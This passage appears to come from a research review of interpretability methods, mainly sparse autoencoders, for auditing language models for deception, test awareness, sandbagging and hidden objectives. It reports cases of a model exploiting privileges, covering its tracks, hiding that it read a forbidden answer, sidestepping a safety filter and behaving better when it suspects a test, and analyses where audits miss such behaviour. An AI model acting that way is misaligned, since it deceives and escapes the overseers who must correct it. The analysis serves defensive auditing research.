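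A score of 0.35 means that the probe usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents fabrication and the denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned a style that accompanied lies in the training examples but happens to accompany honest answers in these conversations. The researchers acknowledge that the two datasets are very different. In a related test on another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the best kind of lie to train on depended on the kind being tested, and training on a mixture of all three was never best. If models had a single variable for all kinds of deception, training on any kind should have worked better than this.

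The "same kind" probes may also depend on wording, since the lies about dangerous knowledge are by definition denials. The probes could use every latent, so the study doesn't show how many they needed. Together with the silent labelled latents in Gemma 2, the results suggest that a dictionary can retain information about lying across many latents while no single labelled latent carries it. But the two studies used different dictionaries and different lies, so nobody has yet shown both findings in the same case.

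### Latents that activated during cover-ups

The strongest evidence against the finding by DeLeeuw's group that deception features stay silent when a model lies comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers used pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for concepts such as deception, and added others they had noticed while reading transcripts. To monitor training, they flagged transcripts in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. They then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, to separate text about deception from the model's own conduct.

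In one episode, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. A latent for concealed or deceptive actions activated while the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, and strategic-manipulation latents activated during the clean-up.

In another case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database that it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened the stated margin of error to look less suspicious, while latents for avoiding suspicion were active. No concerning latents had been active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search was an honest mistake. Inactive latents are better evidence of honesty here than in Secret Agenda, because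 related latents activated later in the same transcript, showing that they could detect this kind of behaviour.

The model's words could have activated some of these latents, since it called the first plan "sneaky" and reasoned openly about looking suspicious in the second case. A third episode, in which the model responded to a safety filter blocking a dangerous setting by writing a comment telling the user to add it by hand, is harder to explain that way. Several secrecy latents activated, although the text didn't mention concealment. A tool that Anthropic used to describe activations in words suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, so the secrecy latents seem to have tracked the evasion rather than a belief that it was wrong.

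These cases suggest that latents learned from stories about people keeping secrets can also activate when the model itself is hiding something. Anthropic also says interpretability analyses indicate that the later Claude Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. But Anthropic examined only two cover-ups in Mythos Preview, too few to estimate how often such latents fail to activate during a cover-up.

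The Mythos Preview experiments also make the steering results harder to interpret. Suppressing a latent for unsafe and risky code made the model less likely to search for login credentials, but so did amplifying it, because the model then identified the risk and refused. In other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and strong amplification reduced it, so a test that uses only strong suppression and strong amplification can miss the increase.

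### Separating the explanations for silence

Secret Agenda could be a better test if researchers varied both the model's role and the role it has to claim in order to win. The model would lie if it were a slug that had to claim to be a snail, or the reverse, and would tell the truth if it had to claim its real role. Neither the role nor the claim alone would then predict whether a speech was a lie, so a latent that tracked only one of them would detect lies no better than chance.

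With several hundred speeches, researchers could choose latents and train probes on half of the data and test them on the rest. The likely causes of silence predict different results:

| Cause of the silence | Probe on full activations | Probe on all latents | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no such variable at this layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The dictionary doesn't capture the variable | Works | Much worse | Fails |
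| Many latents share the variable | Works | Works | Much worse |
| One latent tracks it under another label | Works | Works | Works |

If a latent passed, the researchers would still need to test it on stories in which a character's words contradict that character's role. A latent that also activated there would track lies in general, including those the model only reads about. To test more directly for intent to deceive, they could add a version of the game in which every player knows that the leader has to make a false claim. The model would still say something false, but it wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

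Hollinsworth's group has already shown that probes can pass this type of test. Two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe that reads several layers distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995. Running SAEs on the same two models would show whether any single latent can also distinguish them.

A misleading label is the most plausible explanation for Gemma 2, and the easiest to test. DeLeeuw's group checked a handful of the roughly 16,000 latents, and some of those had labels that were clearly about news or political speech. Nobody seems to have searched the rest for latents that distinguish lies from honest speeches in the game. A variable shared among many latents is also plausible, given the results on Gemma 2 27B and the earlier finding that probes for harmful intent needed about 20 latents.

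Rarity could also contribute. If the frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to Gemma 2, a dictionary of 16,000 latents would learn only concepts that appear at least once in about 16,000 tokens, and a model's own lies are probably much rarer than that in the SAE's training text. Researchers could test this by training two SAEs of the same size, one on text enriched with games in which the model lies. If only that SAE learned a latent for lying, rarity would be the likely reason the other did not.

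A less likely explanation is that the model has no relevant variable. In the Gemma 2 27B study, probes reached 0.92 on the task closest to Secret Agenda, which was convincing a user of something false. But the variable may not be the one an auditor has in mind. In a game where everyone expects bluffing, a model could represent its false statements as good moves rather than as deception.

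## Awareness of being tested in Claude models

Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find latents in Claude models related to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppressing some of these latents changed what the model did. Evaluation awareness should be hard for an SAE to find because it is rare in ordinary text and can last for a whole conversation once it arises, so this result is the best counterexample to the view that SAEs must miss such variables.

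Awareness of being tested matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers can set aside answers in which the model mentions the test, but they can't tell from the answer alone when it has recognised the test without mentioning it.

### Comparing latents across training

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The researchers compared the final model with an early copy saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

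They trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training and applied it to both versions, after checking that its reconstruction error and L0 stayed stable across snapshots. For each of several sets of text, they averaged every latent's activation over all tokens and ranked the latents by how much that average changed between versions. Four of the sets tested for misbehaviour, including one made up of honeypots, which are invented scenarios designed to elicit wrongdoing, such as the model deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

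Four of the latents that grew most on these tests stood out:

| Label | What the latent responds to or promotes | Highest rank among growing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements and invented terms | 1st on honeypots and on research sabotage |
| Machine-generated text | Boilerplate, nonsense and placeholder text | 1st on blackmail |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussions of AI safety and related websites | 2nd on blackmail |
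| Fictional content and entities | Promotes words such as "fictional" | 7th on blackmail |

None of these labels mentions a test, so a search for "evaluation" would have missed all four latents. The researchers interpreted the latents by reading passages that activated them and checking which output words they promoted, then replaced the automatic labels with their own.

The labels suggest that an SAE could pick up a rare variable through latents for common concepts. Fraud, fiction and placeholder text are common on the web, so an SAE has plenty of examples from which to learn latents for them. Claude may have represented the tests partly through these concepts, in which case the SAE didn't need a separate latent for "this is a test". The labels would also fit if Claude noticed that the text was artificial without concluding that anyone was testing it.

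On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the increase there. On the other three tests, they included the model's answers, so the latents may have been responding partly to those remarks.

Ranking by average activation favours persistent variables. An increase of 0.1 on every token raises a latent's average by 0.1, while an increase of 10 on 20 tokens of a 5,000-token transcript raises it by only 0.04. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed most, but cautioned that this didn't rule out strategic deception. Averaging could hide such deception, because a lie may take up only a few tokens.

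The comparison also had a favourable target, because Anthropic suspects that the ability to tell tests from real use was present near the start of post-training and only became more prominent. It suspects this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at telling them apart, compared with earlier models, when the UK AI Security Institute asked it to. The SAE would have no latent for a variable that first appeared after its snapshot, and this absence would be hard to detect from a stable overall reconstruction error.

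### What happened when researchers suppressed the latents

To test whether these representations affect behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were latents, comprising the four above and six others with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two paired prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario.

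| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength had smaller effects on those mentions and produced no misaligned actions. If each of the ten was tested on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in 1,000 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain a rate of 8% or 9%. But most directions gave rates between 0% and 5%, and the lowest nonzero rates reflect only one or two prompts.

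Evaluation awareness explains only part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Even under the most effective suppression, it misbehaved less often than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. The early snapshot was more sensitive, and misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypots when some directions were suppressed.

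The researchers also steered the model during longer simulated conversations in 50 scenarios. Here, suppressing "fake or suspicious content" alone increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one scenario, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" and acknowledged that this violated the policy.

The latent may not work by making the model aware of a test. A model that is worse at noticing anything suspicious might also be easier to misuse in real conversations, and most of the new failures involved going along with harmful instructions. Anthropic later raised a similar possibility, that Claude Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test.

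The latents were also weak predictors of unsteered behaviour. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to the honeypots from the early snapshot. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the four latents separated the aligned from the misaligned only slightly better than chance. The latents can influence behaviour, but an auditor couldn't use them to decide whether a particular answer depended on recognising the test.

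### Choosing latents with contrasting examples

For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training data that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. It also changed how it chose latents, listing the ones that best separated test transcripts in which a model was aware of the test from those in which it wasn't.

Suppressing the chosen directions modestly increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations. Suppressing random latents had similar but weaker effects, so some of the increase probably came from disturbing the model rather than from the particular directions chosen.

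The same system card reports that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests more often as training went on, ending at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet the researchers saw no substantial increase in the evaluation-awareness latents they were monitoring. Those latents may have missed the change, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers monitored the latents on a subset of reinforcement learning transcripts and not on the tests themselves. On three of the tests, a latent for "narrative storytelling prose" was among the ten that grew most. Anthropic suggests that the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as stories. If so, the dictionary did capture a related change, but in a latent whose label doesn't mention tests.

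Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a more systematic version of the search. The researchers listed concepts, including evaluation awareness, deception and distress. They used an automated pipeline to build pairs of contrasting examples for each, then used the pairs to identify matching latents. They monitored these latents on a fraction of the post-training transcripts and used Claude to help filter the flagged cases.

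This search can find a latent regardless of its label. Someone still has to name the concept first, as with a probe, but the dictionary may contain several latents for it, each with its own examples to inspect.

One class of evaluation-awareness latents was active for genuine reasons on about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. For example, the model considered whether it was being tested when a database it needed was empty and when it was asked to prove a false theorem. In most of these cases it said so in the transcript, so the latents mainly confirmed what a reader could have seen.

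Anthropic's suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 used only contrastive vectors and no SAE latents. One vector contrasted a description of the assistant undergoing testing with one of it having an ordinary conversation. Suppressing this vector increased misbehaviour moderately in simulated conversations, to a rate above that of unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the other vectors had much smaller effects, as did suppressing control vectors built from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Misbehaviour stayed near zero on the blackmail, sabotage and financial-crime tests, whichever vector the researchers suppressed.

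They also used an activation oracle, a version of Claude trained to describe activations in words, to check whether suppression removed awareness that the model didn't mention. They sampled 50 tokens from each answer to the blackmail test and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested a test. Suppression nearly eliminated the model's mentions of tests, but by this measure unspoken awareness remained fairly common.

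The rule counts an answer as aware if even one of 50 tokens is positive, so it is sensitive to false alarms. If the oracle gave false positives on 2% of tokens, independently, 64% of answers would count as aware even if none were. The drop under suppression is therefore more informative than the level that remained.

### Rare in one dataset and dense in another

The activation density of an evaluation-awareness latent depends on the text, as it does for the Arabic script latent. Say test transcripts make up a share s of a body of text, and the latent is active on a fraction d of their tokens and nowhere else. Its density in that text is then s × d.

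Suppose test transcripts make up one token in 10 million of a web corpus, and the variable for awareness of being tested is active on half of those tokens. It is then active on one token in 20 million overall. This is below the threshold of about one in 12 million for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, so that SAE would probably have no latent for it. In a dataset made up only of tests, the variable would be active on half of all tokens, so its latent would be dense. If tests made up 1% of the SAE's training text, the variable would be active on 0.5% of tokens, which is common enough to learn and still sparse.

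The Claude Sonnet 4.5 comparison shows this dependence. Latent activations hardly changed between the two snapshots on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on ordinary chat prompts, but most of the affected latents tracked conversation formatting.

Anthropic measured the difference between tests and real use more directly for Claude Mythos Preview, using a tool that describes activations in words. In simulated audits, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts from the company's own use of its coding tool, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. An auditor who sampled only ordinary work could easily conclude that the model almost never has evaluation awareness.

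These rates depend on both the tool and the text. A probe built from contrasting prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions.

Even when a latent for awareness of being tested exists, it can be hard to notice if it is always on. Someone reading a transcript token by token looks for latents that switch on at a telling moment, and can miss one that stays on throughout. Automatic labelling can also miss it when the labeller sees only short passages, since the reason for the model's suspicion may be in a system prompt thousands of tokens earlier. Comparing average activations between datasets or model snapshots solves both problems, provided that the awareness is weaker or absent in one of them.

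### Averaging over a turn

A different solution is to change the SAE's input. In June 2026, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme reported early results on turn-averaged SAEs. They averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in each conversation turn and trained the SAE to reconstruct that average. On a 400-token turn, an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 50 produces 20,000 activations, whereas a turn-averaged SAE with the same L0 produces 50.

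They trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open chat model, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million chatbot conversations. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

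Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When asked to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary latents often tracked specific words or phrases, which makes a turn easy to identify but doesn't necessarily explain what the model was doing. Neither comparison tests whether a latent is active whenever its concept is present.

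A simple model shows which variables gain from averaging. Suppose a variable adds m to the activation along some direction on k of the T tokens in a turn, and everything else varies along that direction with a standard deviation of σ, independently on each token. On one token where the variable is present, the ratio of signal to noise is m/σ. In the average, the signal is km/T and the noise is σ/√T, so the ratio becomes

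(k/√T) × (m/σ)

Averaging over a turn of T tokens therefore helps when the variable is present on more than √T of them, which is 20 tokens in a 400-token turn. In a turn of that length, a variable present throughout becomes 20 times as clear, while one present on a single token becomes one-twentieth as clear. The gain for persistent variables is probably smaller in practice, because neighbouring tokens are similar and their variation cancels less.

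Evaluation awareness often persists across many tokens, so averaging activations over a turn should make it easier to detect. Averaging might not help with a brief act of concealment. In one of the Claude Mythos Preview cover-ups, a latent for concealed actions was active while the model wrote a single line of a configuration file. If that line took up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token turn, averaging would leave 1% of the latent's strength, and it would help only if the latent were active for more than about 45 tokens. An auditor who wants to catch both persistent and brief variables therefore needs an SAE that uses averaged activations as well as one that uses single-token activations.

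The choice of training data matters just as much for a turn-averaged SAE, which still needs enough conversations in which the model recognises a test and enough in which it doesn't.

### Why these successes don't give a miss rate

Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly because the model's answers already mentioned being tested. Over 80% of its answers to the honeypots did so. The researchers also found some of the extra latents for the suppression experiments by inspecting answers that mentioned a test. The SAE helped them study a variable they had good reason to suspect existed, which is easier than finding one that has no visible effect on behaviour.

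The comparison of snapshots depended less on that suspicion. It ranked all latents by how much they changed, and the ranking would have been the same if nobody had thought of evaluation awareness. However, the researchers chose the datasets and then decided which of the top latents mattered. The ten that grew most on the honeypots also included latents for JavaScript code and word fragments. Someone with a different concern might have picked out different ones.

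Comparing activations can also miss a change in what a latent does. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual latents in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during post-training. It also struggled to find a clear relationship between a latent's effect on behaviour and the change in its activation. A latent could therefore become more important to the model's behaviour without becoming more active.

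More recent work has moved away from SAE latents but still has the selection problem. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a Claude-based investigator that reads transcripts using a natural language autoencoder. This tool writes a description of the activation at a single token, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts. In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, its descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being graded, although nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases, the model apparently believed it was being tested and still took an unauthorised action.

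The researchers ran this investigator on transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot, that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. This is a sensible way to explain known problems, but it can't show how often a model has a concerning internal state when its behaviour isn't flagged.

Evaluation awareness remains a problem. Anthropic reports significant rates of it in Claude Mythos 5, some of which the model does not verbalise. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8. It also objects that most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

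A list of successes can't settle whether sparse autoencoders find the variables that matter. Suppose a model has 20 variables an auditor would care about, and five of them show up in its behaviour. If the dictionary has latents for only those five, researchers who start from suspicious behaviour will find a latent every time, even though the dictionary misses the other 15. The one-in-1,000 figure for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same limitation. Anthropic checked that the latents had been active for genuine reasons, but that check doesn't measure how many transcripts involved awareness while the latents were inactive.

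The list of concepts for Claude Opus 4.6 could provide a better measure. Researchers could fix such a list in advance, build contrasting examples for every concept on it, and report how many concepts had a latent that separated new examples. A probe on the full activations would show which of the remaining concepts the model represents at that layer. To measure sensitivity, researchers would also need transcripts in which they know the model has recognised a test, including some in which it doesn't say so. They could get these by training a model to respond to a particular sign of testing without mentioning it. People who don't know the sign could then try to find it.

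## Blind audits of models with hidden behaviour

In a blind audit, the organisers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can count how often the auditors miss it.

### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which is aiming for a high training score instead of what people want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

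Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, treat this as evidence that access to a model's internals helps auditors. They write that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. But that comparison doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. The organisers had planted the objective through training documents, so a team that could search those documents might have found it without an SAE. A fairer test would give several teams the same data and give an SAE to only half of them.

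Marks's group also introduced a simpler method that doesn't use the model's activations. The auditor asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what kind of conversations it was trained on. An automated version of this method later did well in *AuditBench*, where SAEs helped little.

Planting an objective through documents may also make it much more common than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed the technique and generated 40,000 documents for each behaviour. If those documents were mixed into an SAE's training text and each mentioned the behaviour once, the behaviour would stay above the threshold of one token in 12 million until the text grew past 480 billion tokens. A goal that arose by accident would have no such documents describing it.

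### SAEs after the sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning they hid some of their ability on tests. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The other three were benign, but the organisers could give them odd habits to mislead the auditors. The hidden-objective audit had no such decoys.

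The auditors had 160 person-hours and could inspect activations, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three benign ones. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

They did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too much time. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, Taylor's group examined Cedar and Oak with a public SAE that has 65,536 latents. The company Goodfire had trained it on Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Cedar and Oak were made. The group did not analyse the benign models, because they were made from different models.

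The researchers first ran 100 ordinary instructions through each model and counted how often each latent was among the ten most active. In the table, a dash means the latent was not one of that model's ten most frequent.

| Automatic label, shortened | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error | – | 100 | 9 |
| Careful language with hedging | – | 68 | 99 |
| Should reject the user's request | – | – | 60 |
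| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | – | 81 | 35 |
| Step-by-step mathematical reasoning | 20 | – | – |

Taylor and colleagues think the latents for errors, hedging and refusal could have made an auditor suspicious. But an auditor who didn't know the answer would also have had to interpret the Indonesian latent, which was more frequent in Cedar than the hedging latent.

The error latent also doesn't seem to track when Cedar underperforms. Its total activation was 140.8 over the 100 ordinary instructions and 738.0 over 525 test samples, or about 1.41 per sample for each. The hedging latent was weaker on the tests, at 0.45 per sample compared with 0.79 on the ordinary instructions. These latents show that Cedar differs from the original Llama, but a latent for deliberate failure on tests should be more active on the tests.

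Another latent, labelled as acknowledging that information may be incorrect, came closer. Its activity increased more between ordinary instructions and the tests in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with its full ability restored. However, the auditors had no access to the versions needed for this comparison. The latent was also not among Cedar's most active, and its activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar was sandbagging. In Oak, it was no more active when the model was sandbagging than when its ability had been restored.

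False alarms were also a clear risk. On the tests, the most active latent in the original Llama had a label about explaining why the model can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model never explicitly refused. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging, even though the original model was hiding nothing.

Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped. They also noted that training may have taught their models to underperform automatically, without representing the underperformance as deliberate. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for an intention to underperform.

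### SAEs against other tools in AuditBench

Sheshadri's group compared auditing tools on a larger scale, with 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or criticising laws on AI. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents about it and half from example conversations. All then had weaker or stronger training not to confess to it.

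The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

The SAE tool used the same Goodfire dictionary as the sandbagging study. It worked in four steps:

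1. Run the target model on 50 fixed, general prompts.
2. List the 50 most active latents at each token.
3. Remove latents whose labels describe low-level or grammatical patterns.
4. Discard every token where the remaining labels don't share a theme, and show the agent the rest.

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools reached 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. Each uses a second model to write many varied prompts for the target, and none reads activations. The best one has the target continue plain text outside any conversation. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

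Other tools that use a model's internals did not do much better. Five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations. The model in the hidden-objective audit had also learned from documents, so that audit's success rate may overstate how well audits would work on other models.

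The SAE tool clearly helped in one case, a model that criticises proposed AI regulation:

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 15 |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 15 |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. If the SAE had made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would arise by chance in just under 1% of such comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues had 56 models to choose an example from, so the numbers alone are not conclusive. The agent's behaviour is better evidence that the SAE helped, because the agent saw latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared.

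Goodfire trained the dictionary before any of these behaviours existed, so it could not have learned a latent for "criticises AI regulation" from the altered model. The search succeeded because latents for common concepts led to the right subject. The latents that helped reveal evaluation awareness in Claude worked in a similar way.

The failures had several causes, possibly including missing latents. One model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

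Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Neither the SAE nor any other tool that uses internals helped with this model. The SAE prompts were fixed and general, so they may not have led the model to represent an Anthropic researcher. The filter in step 4 could also have removed useful evidence. If a rare latent was active at a token alongside 49 unrelated ones, their labels would share no theme and the tool would discard them all.

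*AuditBench* therefore tests one way of using an SAE, with one fairly small agent, more than it tests the dictionary's coverage. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may learn more from the same evidence. The benchmark also favours methods that use only outputs, because the researchers checked that every model displays its behaviour in suitable conversations. The case for looking inside a model is strongest when a variable doesn't show up in any conversation an auditor can produce, and the benchmark doesn't include any models with such a variable.

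### Discovering concepts that nobody named

SAEs have a better record at open-ended discovery than at detecting a chosen concept. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. SAEs lose to simple methods in tests such as probing and steering, where the researcher specifies a concept at the start, but do well in tests where the aim is to find concepts that nobody specified.

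For example, researchers studying what makes people click on news headlines trained an SAE on vector representations of headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly. In another study, researchers applied SAEs to data on which chatbot answers people prefer and found that people often preferred toxic ones. Here "unknown" means that the researchers couldn't say in advance which concept would matter, though the concept itself may be familiar.

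Peng and Movva's group also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and test a hypothesis about it without using the latent. For example, even if a latent for questions misses half of all questions, researchers can still test whether headlines with questions get more clicks.

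That check corrects bad suggestions but can't add missing ones. An SAE can only reveal concepts that its latents capture, alone or in combination. Someone studying headlines loses little if the dictionary lacks one predictive concept, because the other hypotheses are still useful. But for an auditor trying to rule out a hidden goal, the missing concept may be the only one that matters.

The argument therefore supports using SAEs to look for problems much more than it supports trusting a search that finds none. In *AuditBench*, the latents for AI regulation gave the agent an idea that it could confirm by asking questions, but the agent could have concluded very little from their absence.

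### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor assigns probability p to a model having some hidden variable. If it does, let c be the probability that the dictionary has a matching latent, and s the probability that the search then reveals the variable. For the search to succeed, the prompts must bring out the variable, the latent must activate and the auditor must recognise it.

If the variable exists, the search finds it with probability cs and misses it with probability 1 − cs. If it doesn't exist, there is nothing to find. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the variable exists after the search finds nothing is

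p(1 − cs) / (p(1 − cs) + 1 − p) = p(1 − cs) / (1 − pcs)

Suppose p is 0.1, c is 0.6 and s is 0.5. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would have the variable, and the search would find it in 30 of them and miss it in 70. The other 900 models would also give clean results, so 70 of the 970 clean results would be wrong. A clean result would therefore lower the auditor's probability that a model has the variable from 10% to only about 7.2%.

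The next table shows how this changes with other values, all of them illustrative:

| Coverage c | Success of the search s | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 5.8% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.1% |

Searching the same dictionary twice would raise s from 0.5 to 0.75 if the two searches were independent. But while c is 0.6, more searches can't lower the probability below 4.3%, because they can't find a latent that the dictionary doesn't contain. Lowering it to 1% would require cs to be about 0.91.

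A second dictionary could raise c, but probably by less than if the two dictionaries' misses were independent, since SAEs trained on similar text tend to miss the same rare concepts. Adding a different kind of method may raise c more.

False alarms don't change the formula if they are equally likely whether or not the variable exists, since they then reduce the number of clean results in both cases by the same proportion. They still matter in practice, because an auditor used to false alarms may dismiss a real finding.

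The regulation case in *AuditBench* gives a rough idea of s in favourable conditions. The SAE tool always used the same prompts, so the agent should have seen much the same latents in all 16 runs, but it named the behaviour in only eight. The search therefore failed about half the time even though the dictionary held useful evidence.

We can also replace cs with the benchmark's overall success rates. If the starting probability is 10%, a miss by the best tool, which succeeded 58.0% of the time, would lower it to about 4.5%. With the average success rate for the hardest models, 22.2%, a miss would lower it only to about 8.0%. Both success rates are generous, because the agent had ten guesses and didn't have to know which was right. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent always submitted guesses, so it never had to decide whether a model had one.

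A clean SAE result may still be worth more than a clean behavioural test. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model without one. A behavioural test would have no chance of detecting such an objective, so passing it would leave the probability of a hidden objective at 10%. An SAE search with even a modest chance of finding the objective would lower that probability if it found nothing. Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless consider interpretability too immature to verify on its own that a model has no hidden objective. They want auditors to collect three kinds of internal evidence: linear probes, experiments that swap activations between runs, and comparisons of a model before and after training.

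### Why coverage is unknown for real models

Measuring c requires a list of the variables a model represents, and nobody has one. The illustrative 0.6 happens to match the share of London boroughs that had a latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, but that figure covers only place names in one SAE. For hidden goals, c would be lower if they were rarer, spread over more latents or absorbed into the decoder bias. It would be higher if they were unusually strong or shared a latent with a common concept.

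Researchers could use blind audits to estimate c and s for planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could count how many of the 14 behaviours have a latent that detects them about as well as a probe does. That share would be an estimate of c, and the agent's success on those behaviours would help to estimate s.

With so few behaviours, the estimate would be imprecise. If eight had a matching latent, the plausible range for c would be roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The estimate would also apply only to behaviours that someone had chosen and planted. In the *AuditBench* models that learned from conversations, half of the training conversations demonstrated the hidden behaviour. A behaviour that appeared naturally in one in 10,000 conversations would be 5,000 times rarer, and the model might represent it much more weakly.

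In *AuditBench*, coverage may instead be too low, because the SAE was trained on the original Llama and may lack latents for anything the later training introduced. An SAE trained on the altered model could cover more. Coverage of planted behaviours could therefore be higher or lower than coverage of natural ones.

### How far laboratories rely on SAEs

Anthropic used SAE latents in several of its pre-release audits and has since added the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method and how it helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. On a benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately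 misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This matters because access to training data complicates the hidden-objective result.

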